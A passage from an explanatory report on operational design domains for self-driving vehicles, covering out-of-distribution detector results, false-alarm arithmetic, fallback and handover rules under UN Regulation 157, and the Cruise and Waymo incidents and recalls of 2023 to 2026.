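The practical results are also weak. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *ICONIC-444*, photographed over 3.1 million objects, mostly food, in a prototype sorting machine and tested 22 detectors. Benchmarks usually set the threshold so that a detector accepts 95% of familiar images. Krumpl and colleagues also set it at 99%, because throwing away 5% of good produce is usually unacceptable. The table gives the share of unfamiliar images that three of the detectors wrongly accepted at that stricter setting:

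| Detector | Other foods | Non-food objects | Unrelated photographs | Simulated faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM (best overall) | 54.6% | 36.9% | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 68.3% | 58.3% | 35.5% | 32.5% |
| Largest probability | 87.8% | 82.5% | 75.8% | 79.7% |

GRAM, which compares patterns in the network's intermediate layers, is excellent at recognising photographs unrelated to food sorting. But on a task with almonds, even at the looser 95% setting, it accepted 58% of cigarette butts and 91% of wood pellets.

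Results also depend heavily on the test set. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) compared detectors on five sets of photographs, and the one with the best average wrongly accepted 3% of unfamiliar images from one set and 73% from another. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, suggest that some tests may be too easy partly because they take their unfamiliar images from a different collection, as most do. A detector can then exploit differences between the collections that are unrelated to what the images show. They instead found 655 mislabelled photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, that showed subjects belonging to none of its 1,000 classes. At the 95% setting, every combination of model and detector accepted at least 51% of these photographs.

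These benchmarks are for classifying single images. The shuttle has to locate several objects in a moving scene, and Dario and colleagues note that far fewer detectors exist for that task.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a monitor much better than these can produce mostly false alarms if the shuttle rarely leaves its domain. Suppose it is outside for 1 minute in 1,000, and the monitor catches 95% of those minutes and raises a false alarm in 1% of the others. In 100,000 minutes:

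- 100 minutes are outside the domain, of which the monitor catches 95 and misses 5;
- 99,900 minutes are inside, and the monitor raises a false alarm in 999 of them.

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, or about 9%, are real. In a fourteen-hour day, the shuttle would spend less than one minute outside its domain but have about eight minutes of false alarms, so its staff would soon learn to ignore the monitor.

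The share of alarms that are true depends strongly on how much time the shuttle spends outside its domain. If it were outside 5% of the time, the same monitor would give 4,750 true alarms and 950 false ones, so 83% would be true. An alarm about rain is therefore more likely to be true when showers are forecast, and designers can make the alarm threshold depend on the forecast.

A persistence check raises the alarm only if the problem lasts, for example for ten seconds. This prevents false alarms from momentary glitches, such as spray from a passing lorry, but not from mud on the lens, which keeps producing the same wrong reading. It also delays real alarms, and at 40 km/h the shuttle covers 111 m in ten seconds.

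Independent sources can help with both problems. The next table assumes monitors of the same quality as before whose errors are completely unrelated:

| Rule | True alarms | Misses | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 95 | 5 | 999 | 9% |
| Either of two | almost 100 | fewer than 1 | 1,988 | 5% |
| Both of two | 90 | 10 | 10 | 90% |
| Any two of three | 99 | 1 | 30 | 77% |

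Requiring two monitors to agree removes nearly all the false alarms but doubles the misses. If the operator can add a third monitor, requiring any two of the three to agree is usually better.

Real sources are seldom fully independent. If a tenth of each monitor's false alarms had a cause that also set off the other, requiring both to agree would leave about 108 false alarms instead of 10, and the share of alarms that were real would fall from 90% to about 45%. The voting on Air France 447 failed because ice affected several sensors at once. A roof gauge and a weather radar are less likely to fail together than two cameras behind the same windscreen.

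Counting minutes also doesn't show how late an alarm comes. A monitor that detects every twenty-minute exit one minute late catches 95% of the minutes outside the domain, but the shuttle can travel 667 m before the alarm. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that learn by trial and error, therefore reports detection delay alongside error rates.

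## Falling back safely when the domain is left

By the time a monitor raises an alarm, a vehicle may have travelled several hundred metres outside its domain. It then has to reach safety without endangering anyone around it. It has five main options, listed here from the least disruptive to the most:

| Fallback | What it needs | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Continue within tighter limits | evidence that the vehicle is safe within them | the fault is worse than the vehicle's diagnosis |
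| Hand over to a person on board | a driver who is available, and enough time | the driver takes the wheel without understanding the situation |
| Get remote help | a connection and a free operator | the connection fails, or many vehicles call at once |
| Leave the road and stop | working sensors and steering, and somewhere to stop | the manoeuvre itself hurts someone |
| Stop in lane | working brakes | a vehicle behind runs into it, or it blocks the road |

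The choice of fallback depends on what still works, how much time is left, whether a person can help and where the vehicle can stop. If the example shuttle loses one camera on a dry afternoon, it can probably carry on at a lower speed. If the rain exceeds the shuttle's limit, the shuttle should pull into a stopping place, because a remote operator cannot extend the cameras' range. If the steering fails, the shuttle can only brake.

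### Continuing in a smaller domain

A manufacturer normally defines a domain for a vehicle with no faults. In the 2018 University of Waterloo thesis *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, Colwell proposes changing the domain during operation to match what the vehicle can still do. Colwell and colleagues call the result a restricted operational domain. For example, a sensor failure that shortens the vehicle's detection range would rule out some conditions but not all.

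The shuttle's earlier figures show how this could work. Suppose a fault halves the distance at which it detects a pedestrian in dark clothing:

| Conditions | Detects at, after the fault | Normal top speed | Restricted top speed | Stops in, at restricted speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, daylight | 30.0 m | 40 km/h | 40 km/h | 17.9 m |
| Dry, street lighting | 18.0 m | 40 km/h | 30 km/h | 11.1 m |
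| Rain, daylight | 18.0 m | 40 km/h | 30 km/h | 15.7 m |
| Rain, street lighting | 10.8 m | 30 km/h | 20 km/h | 7.9 m |

A fault can put a vehicle outside its restricted domain even though nothing around it has changed. On a wet night at 30 km/h, the shuttle needs 15.7 m to stop, but the fault has cut its sensing range to 10.8 m. If it brakes gently, at 2 m/s², it slows to 20 km/h in 1.4 seconds and is back inside the restricted domain.

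*Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems*, a set of slides by Czarnecki, one of Colwell's co-authors, describes a system in which one monitor checks the health of the components, a manager sets the restricted domain, and another monitor checks whether the vehicle is inside it. If the main driving system fails completely, a much simpler one takes over, with its own monitor. The Waterloo research vehicle had a secondary path that used no machine learning, so an image that caused errors in the main path's neural networks would not necessarily make both paths fail.

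Colwell implemented the approach as a proof of concept, which does not show that it makes a vehicle safer. Each restricted domain needs its own safety claim and tests. A vehicle with ten components that can fail has ten single faults and 45 pairs of faults to consider. A team will probably define restricted domains for the few most likely faults and have the vehicle stop for all the others.

### Handing over to a driver

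A level 3 system can ask the person in the driving seat to take over. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out how this must happen in cars with automated lane keeping, which drive themselves on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. The 01 series of amendments, in force since January 2023, raised the maximum speed from 60 to 130 km/h. A later supplement, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 4 to the 01 series of amendments* (2025), covers lane changes and what happens when the engine restarts. In 2026 the UN working party GRVA supported a clarification about using the system in more than one territory.

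The handover has four steps:

1. The car issues a transition demand, a request to take over that combines a visual signal with a sound or a vibration. It also switches off any film or game on its built-in screens.
2. The car keeps driving. It may slow down, but it may not stop unless the situation requires it, for example because something is blocking the lane.
3. After four seconds at most, the warning becomes stronger and must include something the driver can feel.
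4. If the driver has still not responded, the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, in which it brings itself to a stop. It may not start this until at least ten seconds after the demand, except after a severe failure.

During the manoeuvre, the car should aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s². It may brake harder for a moment to get the driver's attention, or after a severe failure. It must stop in whichever place reduces the risk most. A car approved for more than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre so it can reach a hard shoulder.

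The formula for the shuttle's stopping distance also gives the distance from the demand to a standstill if the wait replaces the reaction time. At 130 km/h, or 36.1 m/s, the car covers 361 m in ten seconds and another 163 m while braking at 4 m/s², for a total of 524 m, compared with about 200 m at 60 km/h. A lane change adds to this distance, because the car normally has to wait three seconds after the manoeuvre begins before starting one.

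The regulation treats planned exits from the domain differently from unplanned ones. If the driver's motorway exit is coming up, the car must issue the demand early enough to stop before reaching it, which at top speed means at least 524 m ahead. For an unplanned event, such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings, the car only has to issue the demand when it detects the problem. If the lane markings disappear without warning at 130 km/h, the car may have to drive safely outside its domain for about half a kilometre, steering without markings for 361 m and then for another 163 m while it stops.

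At 130 km/h, a car that detects an obstacle in its lane 150 m ahead would reach it in just over four seconds without braking, well before the ten-second wait is over. It has to brake immediately at about 4.3 m/s² to stop in time. The regulation requires the system to be able to do this without the driver's help.

### How quickly and how well drivers take over

Ten seconds is well above the average takeover time, though drivers can take longer when there is no emergency. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues pooled 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (2019) and found a mean of about 2.7 seconds. But many of those studies put drivers in an emergency, which makes them react faster. Eriksson and Stanton, in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take over with no urgent hazard ahead, and the times ranged from 1.9 to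 25.7 seconds.

Drivers who have taken the wheel may still drive poorly at first. In a simulator study by Merat, Jamson and colleagues, *Transition to Manual* (2014), drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering after the automation switched off. A car at 130 km/h covers about 1.3 to 1.4 km in that time. In a 2013 simulator study, Gold and colleagues gave drivers either five or seven seconds before they reached an obstacle. Those with five seconds decided faster but generally drove worse.

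A driver who grabs the wheel after three seconds and steers badly is harder to protect than one who doesn't respond. The car stops itself if there is no response, but the system switches off once the driver takes over. The regulation partly addresses this. During a handover, the car may treat a hand on the wheel as a takeover only if the driver also seems attentive, for instance by looking at the road or the mirrors. It may then keep correcting the steering while gradually reducing its help. Neither measure establishes that the driver has noticed a hazard such as a lorry in the next lane.

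The car also has to check throughout the trip that the driver is available. It needs at least two signs, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, from the last 30 seconds. Without them it gives a warning, and if the driver doesn't respond within 15 seconds, it issues a transition demand. A driver who falls asleep could go 45 seconds before the demand, plus at least ten more before the car begins to stop. This is acceptable only if the car can operate safely without the driver throughout that time, including when it leaves its domain.

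### Why a stopped vehicle is not always safe

A level 4 vehicle's last resort is a minimal risk condition. The term means only that the risk is lower than if the trip had continued. In their 2026 paper on remote driving, Brettin and colleagues cite a taxonomy by Stolte and colleagues that distinguishes this condition from a safe state, in which there is no unreasonable risk. A shuttle that has stopped just beyond a blind bend may be in a minimal risk condition but not in a safe state.

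The stop can cause a crash before the vehicle even comes to rest. Brettin, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving*, simulated a remotely driven vehicle that brakes to a standstill when it loses its connection while a human driver follows behind. They took about 186,000 starting positions and speeds from drone recordings of a straight city street. The human driver braked at up to 3.41 m/s², which is firm but well short of an emergency stop. The table gives the share of starting scenes that ended in a collision, with the range covering two models of how the driver behaves:

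| Driver's reaction time | Vehicle in front brakes at 3.41 m/s² | Vehicle in front brakes half as hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 8–9% | 1% |
| 1.5 s | 27–47% | 6–7% |
| 2.0 s | 49–73% | 19–35% |
| 2.5 s | 65–86% | 37–83% |

If two vehicles start at the same speed and brake equally hard, the one behind hits the one in front whenever its gap, measured in seconds, is shorter than its driver's reaction time. At 40 km/h, a car following 15 m behind has a gap of 1.35 seconds, so it avoids a collision if its driver reacts in one second but not if the driver takes one and a half.

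These percentages are not crash rates for real traffic, because the researchers kept only scenes in which one vehicle was following another, many scenes came from consecutive frames of the same pair, and the simulation did not model how often connections fail. The researchers offer it as a plausibility check, and it is enough to show that braking in lane is not automatically safe at city speeds. Braking more gently helps the driver behind, but the vehicle then travels further towards whatever is in front.

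#### The Cruise crash

Pulling over usually seems better than stopping in lane, but it depends on the vehicle correctly detecting what is around it. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked, ran her over and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at around 7 mph and adding to her serious injuries.

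Later that month, California suspended Cruise's permits to run driverless cars. In November, Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that a car would stay where it was after a similar crash.

The car was still within its domain, on a city street at night in conditions where Cruise offered its service, and the manoeuvre was a response to a collision. A domain exit can trigger the same kind of manoeuvre, which can go wrong in the same way. The software chose a sensible response to the crash it had inferred, but the actual crash was different. Staying still would have been right because it did not depend on knowing where the woman was. Brettin and colleagues argue that a manoeuvre performed without analysing the surroundings should not count as a minimal risk manoeuvre, even if it ends in a minimal risk condition.

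#### The San Francisco power outage

A stop that is reasonable for one vehicle can be dangerous when hundreds make it at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and put out traffic signals across the city. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that they should proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests came in so fast that a backlog formed and some cars waited in the road for an answer.

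During a December power outage in San Francisco, Waymo's robotaxis made nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes, according to city officials citing the company's data (ABC7 News, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). One car may account for several of those stops. People had to move more than 60 of the cars by hand, and a city supervisor described fire engines and buses stuck behind them. Some of the cars also blocked each other, according to a commentary from Stanford CIS, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order.

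The same backlog also delayed the city's requests for help. Its dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold.

A blackout can quickly overwhelm remote help. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars that each ask for help once every ten hours, and staff can answer 300 requests an hour. Staff can easily handle the normal load of 100 requests an hour. If a blackout makes each moving car ask twice an hour, the load rises to 2,000. Cars stop while they wait for help, so the queue grows until 850 are waiting and the 150 still moving make only 300 requests an hour, matching what staff can answer.

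Philip Koopman, a safety researcher who co-wrote the list of domain factors described earlier, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. This fits Waymo's account that the cars could handle dark signals but sent more requests for confirmation than the fleet could handle. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out mobile networks, which remote help depends on. An earthquake could both trigger requests for help and cut the cars off from it.

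Waymo eventually paused the service, told its cars to park and brought them back to their depots in waves. It has since begun giving the cars information about power cuts so that they request confirmation less often. This should help in the next blackout, but not necessarily in a flood or fire that triggers requests for other reasons. A more general solution is to make the capacity of the remote staff a condition of the domain. The operator would then start taking cars off the road when the queue of requests reached, say, 50, while the cars could still park without help.

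Someone also has to move vehicles that remain stuck. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo and city officials agreed that the company relied too much on emergency crews to do this, according to SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*.

### Where remote driving is permissible

Waymo's staff give advice while the car continues to drive itself. In remote driving, by contrast, a person steers and brakes over a radio link. Some companies promote remote driving as a way to extend a vehicle's domain, but the vehicle may have no safe way to stop if the link fails, as in the earlier construction-site example.

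Other proposals restrict remote driving to areas with a good mobile signal. Brettin and colleagues object that nobody can guarantee a connection, since it depends on masts and network traffic that the manufacturer doesn't control. They therefore propose limiting the domain for remote driving to conditions in which the vehicle can stop adequately without a connection. A system built only for stopping could stop the vehicle in conditions that the main automated driving system cannot handle.

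Their example is a vehicle on a motorway with a speed limit of 80 km/h:

| Weather | Can it drive itself? | Can it stop safely without a connection? | May a remote operator drive it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | yes | yes | yes |
| Rain | no | yes | yes |
| Snow | no | no | no |

When it starts to rain, the vehicle hands control to the operator and the trip continues. An authority might therefore permit the service in summer but not in winter. If it snowed in summer, the vehicle would have to stop as soon as the snow began.

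The proposal is conceptual, and Brettin and colleagues report no experiments. Its main drawback is that the stopping system has to perceive the road, choose a path and avoid other vehicles in the rain without human help. They accept that the stopping system is therefore a level 4 system, although many people see remote driving as a way to avoid building one. Its task is still easier than driving the whole route, because it only has to work for the few seconds or minutes before the vehicle stops. The proposal also limits how far remote driving can extend a domain, since the stopping system has to work in every added condition.

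German law requires a self-driving vehicle to put itself into a minimal-risk state when it reaches the limits of its defined operating area. Brettin and colleagues point out that this makes it unclear whether the vehicle may instead call a remote operator and carry on.

### When the fallback has to start

These cases imply that a vehicle must start its fallback early enough to finish it before leaving its domain, and that the fallback must also work just outside the domain.

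The first part covers exits that the vehicle can foresee. If W is the time between the first reliable warning and the exit, D the time needed to choose a fallback and F the time needed to complete it, then the vehicle needs

W ≥ D + F

The value of F depends on the route as well as the vehicle. If the shuttle drives at 20 km/h and must be off the road within two minutes, it needs a stopping place at least every 667 m. Before crossing a bridge with nowhere to stop, it should check that its conditions will hold until it reaches the far side. Crossing a one-kilometre bridge at 40 km/h takes 90 seconds, so a one-minute forecast is too short.

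The second part covers late warnings and sudden exits. Suppose that rain has a limit L and can increase at a rate r, and that the monitor raises the alarm a time m after the limit is passed. By the time the shuttle has stopped, the rain may have reached

L + r × (m + D + F)

A shuttle with a rain limit of 5 mm/h for normal passenger trips may have to complete its fallback in heavier rain. If the rain increases by 1 mm/h each minute, the alarm is one minute late and the shuttle takes two minutes to choose and complete the fallback, the rain will have reached 8 mm/h by the end. The team therefore needs evidence that the fallback works in rain of up to 8 mm/h. If it has evidence only up to 7 mm/h, it can lower the limit to 4 mm/h, improve the monitor or add stopping places so that the shuttle gets off the road sooner.

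The formula cannot cover conditions that change all at once, such as when a repair crew's barriers appear just around a corner. The team has to list the sudden exits it can think of and test the fallback in each one. The tests should include other road users, because a stop that is safe on an empty track may be dangerous in town with a bus close behind. Unnecessary stops expose people to the same danger for no benefit, so the team also has to count the harm caused by false alarms.

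## Finding missing conditions after deployment

Engineers can test a vehicle only in conditions they have thought of, so operators learn about some other conditions from incidents on the road. Waymo's record in 2026 is the best-documented case. Its driverless cars drove into flood water and into closed freeway lanes, and US recall rules required the company to describe the faults in public filings.

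### Four kinds of failure

When a vehicle gets into trouble in some condition, investigators can ask four questions to work out what failed. The examples use the invented shuttle.

| Failure | Question that identifies it | Shuttle example | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | Does the domain mention the condition? | ice, before the designers added a minimum road temperature | add the condition |
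| Unrecognised | Did the vehicle detect it? | the camera misses cones lying flat in the gutter | improve the sensors, the model or the data sources |
| Mishandled | Did the vehicle respond correctly? | the shuttle detects 8 cm of water and only slows down | change the response |
| Outdated | Did the vehicle once cope with it? | the town rebuilds a junction after the survey | survey again and update |

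A wrong diagnosis leads to a useless repair. Adding "standing water" to a domain does not help a car that already detects water and drives into it. One incident can also involve several failures.

### Flood water

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and drove on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted. TTNews places the event in San Antonio, and CultureMap San Antonio (2026) reports that the flood swept the car away.

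Waymo narrowed its domain, which it calls the "approved scope of operation", the same day. It used weather controls and map changes to exclude more of the conditions in which a car might meet a flooded, higher-speed road. Four days later, its Safety Board decided to recall 3,791 driving systems.

The main failure was in the car's response, since it had detected the water. It had classed the water only as "potentially" impassable, so it did not know whether the road was safe to drive through. It should have treated the road as outside its domain, but it slowed down instead. The domain was probably missing a condition as well. Waymo excluded additional conditions afterwards, so the earlier domain must have allowed cars onto some fast roads when flooding was likely. It is unclear from the filing whether deep water itself was already excluded.

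In May, another Waymo car became stranded in Atlanta after a heavy downpour. Waymo had decided on the recall on 24 April, although CultureMap San Antonio presents it as a response to this incident. Waymo had also already applied the narrower scope to every affected car, so the incident suggests that the new limits did not keep cars away from every flood. The filing does not cover the incident, so it is unclear whether the car detected the water or whether the limits applied to that road.

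Waymo was carrying passengers in San Antonio again by 18 September, after a few weeks of driving there without customers. It had adjusted its weather alerts to react quickly to heavy rain and improved the software that detects flood water and changes the route.

Two pauses in November went further than the April limits. Waymo suspended its whole Bay Area service on 18 November during heavy rain and local flooding, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*. It stopped again at 4 a.m. on 23 November because severe storms and exceptionally high tides were forecast, as ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports. City officials had asked people to avoid nonessential travel, so the pause probably caused passengers little inconvenience. It meant that nobody had to rely on a car to recognise a flood, but it gave no evidence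 of whether the cars had become better at recognising one.

### Closed freeway lanes

The construction-zone problem also began in April. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), another Waymo filing, lists one event on 11 April and five on 19 April in which cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned freeway roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had operational measures in place, including better awareness of closures.

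On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo said the cars had wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. The Washington Times (2026) quotes a passenger who remembered the car behaving erratically as the lanes merged. The passenger's account fits the first explanation, at least for that car.

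Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 systems. It began installing new software on 16 June and began to resume freeway operations on 25 June, 38 days after the Bay Area events. The software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned roadworks and to let remote staff do more for a car that entered a construction zone. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reports that freeway rides were only starting to return in late July.

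The problem then recurred. Waymo recorded eight closed-lane events between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Waymo had made an update on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to Wilkins (2026) in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. Three days later, three cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed for construction.

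California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. It called their freeway operation an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, and noted that the latest events followed earlier restrictions and corrective action. Waymo then paused freeway service in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, the other places that had it. On 19 November it filed a recall covering 4,488 vehicles. At the end of the month it was still working on a remedy and was keeping the cars off freeways in the meantime.

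#### Waymo's account

Waymo attributed the closed-lane recall to "unusual circumstances" and reported no collisions or injuries from those events, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company also cites its overall record, putting its serious crashes 95% below the level for human drivers and its injury crashes 82% below.

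These figures are averages over all of Waymo's driverless miles, and only a tiny part of those miles are in closed freeway lanes. A car could have these averages and still be dangerous to road workers. The eleven events without a collision aren't very reassuring either. If each had carried an independent 24% chance of a collision, there would still be about a 5% chance of having none.

The counts do not show whether the June software helped. Waymo recorded 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. An investigator would also need to know how many freeway miles the cars drove in each period and how many closures they passed correctly.

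### Classifying the events

Three other problems from the same period help to distinguish the failures. In one of them, on 10 November, the day after the last three closed-lane events, a Waymo car tried to pass a police "traffic break" on a Bay Area freeway. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that a patrol car makes a traffic break by weaving slowly across all the lanes with its lights on to hold traffic back. The Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked it. No cones or signs mark a traffic break, and drivers have to work out what the patrol car's movements mean. Koopman and Fratrik's list includes this kind of social convention and PAS 1883 omits it, so the traffic break is the best candidate here for a missing condition.

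Another of Waymo's November recalls followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. The car followed the officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. An older problem led to a recall in December 2025. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo cars that were stopped or stopping for a school bus set off again while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the remedy had failed, because most of the violations came after Waymo said it had installed the new software.

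| Event | Most likely failure | What remains unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| San Antonio flood | mishandled, with a missing limit on flood risk | whether deep water was already outside the domain |
| Atlanta flood | unknown | whether the car detected the water |
| Six Phoenix entries | unrecognised | whether the cars had data on planned closures |
| Seven Bay Area entries in May | unrecognised, mishandled or both | which explanation applies to each car |
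| Eleven entries in October and November | unrecognised, perhaps also mishandled | why the June software did not prevent them |
| Police traffic break | missing | whether the domain covered it |
| Officer hidden from view | mishandled | whether the car still allowed for the officer's presence |
| School buses | mishandled | why violations continued after the remedy |

Waymo's flood and construction-zone filings do not describe the full domain, so outsiders cannot confirm that any condition was missing from it. They also cannot tell whether the construction zones in the freeway events were outside the domain or whether the cars should have been able to drive through them.

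The autumn entries are the hardest to explain. The first repair may have been too narrow, since the June recall concerned construction zones and the November one concerned closed lanes more broadly. But that cannot explain the three entries on 9 November, which were into lanes closed for construction. The published accounts also do not rule out some other change since June, such as in the software, the number of freeway trips or the way crews set out their cones.

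### Drift

Drift is a lasting change in operating conditions after a team has defined and tested its domain. It can make the team's evidence outdated even if nobody alters the vehicle.

Roads can change after the system is deployed. Suppose the town adds a cycle lane, separated by plastic posts, to a street on the shuttle's route. The street is still on the map, its speed limit is the same, and all ten conditions of the domain can still hold. But cyclists now pass on the inside as the shuttle turns, which never happened in its tests, and its training images contain no such posts.

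Other road users can also change their behaviour. On a wet afternoon, the shuttle needs 26.1 m to stop from 40 km/h. Suppose that in its first month, 1 in 1,000 pedestrians who cross in front of it step out closer than that. Over the next year, people learn that the shuttle always brakes for them, and the figure rises to 4 in 1,000. The shuttle now faces four times as many encounters in which braking alone cannot prevent a collision. A survey before launch could not have measured this change because the shuttle itself caused it.

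### Signals that reveal a problem

Crashes are too rare to reveal drift quickly. Suppose the operator's fleet runs for 1,000 hours a week and has one crash per 100,000 hours, or about one every two years. If the crash rate doubled, there would be about one a year, and the operator might need years to be sure of the change.

Near misses are much more common than crashes. The operator might define one as hard braking with less than a second left before a collision, and normally record two per 1,000 hours. In four weeks, or 4,000 hours, it would expect eight. If the rate doubled, it would expect 16. At the old rate, 16 or more would occur less than 1% of the time. This works only if near misses and crashes have similar causes, so staff need to examine the recordings as well as count the near misses.

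Requests for remote help show where something has changed. If a junction that never caused requests starts causing five a week, someone should visit it. The total number of requests is harder to interpret because it also depends on the software. If requests fall after an update like the one Waymo made following the San Francisco blackout, that does not mean the roads have become easier to drive.

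The total number of monitor alarms may barely rise even when a system spends much more time outside its domain. The domain monitor in the earlier example raised 1,094 alarms in 100,000 minutes, of which only 95 were real. If the shuttle's time outside its domain doubled from 100 to 200 minutes, the number of real alarms would double to 190, but the total would rise by only 9%, to 1,188, because most of the alarms are false. The operator therefore has to check a sample of alarms to estimate how many are real, and track that number separately from the total.

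All three signals can miss a condition that the vehicle does not recognise. A car that drives past a closure sign without detecting it may never brake, ask for help or raise an alarm. An operator needs information from outside the vehicle to find such cases. It could compare each night's routes with the road authority's list of closures to find any car that had crossed a closed section. Reports from police, road workers and passengers, and public video like the widely shared footage of the traffic break, can also help.

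### Is narrowing the domain a real remedy?

The best argument for narrowing the domain is speed. Waymo restricted its cars on the day of the San Antonio flood, but took four weeks after the May freeway events to begin installing new software. Engineers can narrow a domain before they understand the cause of a failure, and they avoid the new faults that a hurried software change could introduce. Narrowing also corrects the safety claim so that it no longer covers conditions in which the system has just failed.

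The objection to narrowing the domain is that it relabels a lack of competence as a limit on use. After Waymo changed its scope, a car that met an unexpected flood on a fast road could still slow down and drive in. The manufacturer could classify the resulting crash as outside the domain, so it would not count against the safety claim. Its average crash rate might even improve because its cars were driving fewer difficult miles. In its public statement on the flood recall, quoted by Traffic Technology Today, Waymo described the problem as "an area of improvement".

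NHTSA did not treat the narrower scope as a full repair. In NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter to Waymo, the agency attributed the problem to the software, recorded the new limits as an interim remedy and required an amended report describing the final one. This was the right approach, as some invented figures show. Suppose a fleet would meet 20 impassable floods a year and drive into half of them:

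| Remedy | Floods met | Share driven into | Cars in flood water per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| Narrower domain | 2 | 50% | 1 |
| Better response | 20 | 5% | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 5% | 0.1 |

Narrowing the operational design domain reduces how often a car meets the condition, and repairing the software reduces how often it fails when it does. Doing both prevents far more failures than doing either alone. The repair also protects the car when it meets the condition unexpectedly, because a forecast was wrong or a water main burst.

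Narrowing the domain also works better when the operator can identify the excluded condition before a trip. A ban on freeways is easy to enforce because a road's type is on the map and does not change during the journey. A limit based on flood risk depends on forecasts and on knowing which roads flood. Closed lanes are even harder to identify in advance, since crews can close one at short notice. Waymo responded by excluding all freeways, including thousands of miles of open road, to keep its cars out of a few closed lanes. This should be effective, but it moves trips onto city streets, which have more pedestrians and where crews also put out cones. Before relying on the ban, Waymo would need to check whether its cars make the same mistakes there.

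## Expanding the domain step by step

An operator that has narrowed its domain usually wants to widen it again, and most new services start small with the intention of growing. A careful team can widen a domain in five steps:

1. Name the new conditions, and any old ones that have to change.
2. Work out which of the existing evidence still applies.
3. Collect evidence in the new conditions, with a person ready to take over.
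4. Write down which results would reverse the change.
5. Release it to a few vehicles.

Suppose the town wants the example shuttle to run with up to 2 cm of snow on the road. Its domain requires a road temperature of at least 3 °C, which rules out almost all lying snow, so the designers have to lower that limit. But they set the limit to keep the shuttle off ice, and a snowy road at −5 °C may also be icy. They need a new condition that excludes ice, such as a minimum level of grip.

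### Which evidence carries over

A piece of evidence carries over if nothing it depends on has changed. For the shuttle, the team might reach these answers:

| Existing evidence | Does it apply in snow? |
|---|---|
| The brakes respond to commands on time | yes, down to the coldest temperature tested |
| The shuttle stops in 17.9 m from 40 km/h | no, because the road has less grip |
| The model detects a dark coat at 60 m | no, because falling snow hides people |
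| The map shows every lane correctly | partly, because snow covers the lane lines |
| There is a stopping place every 667 m | partly, because ploughs may fill some with snow |

The earlier formula for stopping distance still applies on snow, but with a new braking rate. If the shuttle can brake at only 1.5 m/s², it needs 46.7 m to stop from 40 km/h. If it detects pedestrians at 30 m, it has to slow to about 30 km/h, so that it can stop in 27.3 m.

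Miles driven in the old domain, however many, don't show how often the shuttle will fail in a new condition. If it drives a million dry miles without a failure, we can be 95% confident that it fails less than once in about 333,000 dry miles, but it could still fail far more often in snow. If it failed once in 1,000 snowy miles, and snow made up 5% of its winter driving, it would fail about once in 20,000 winter miles.

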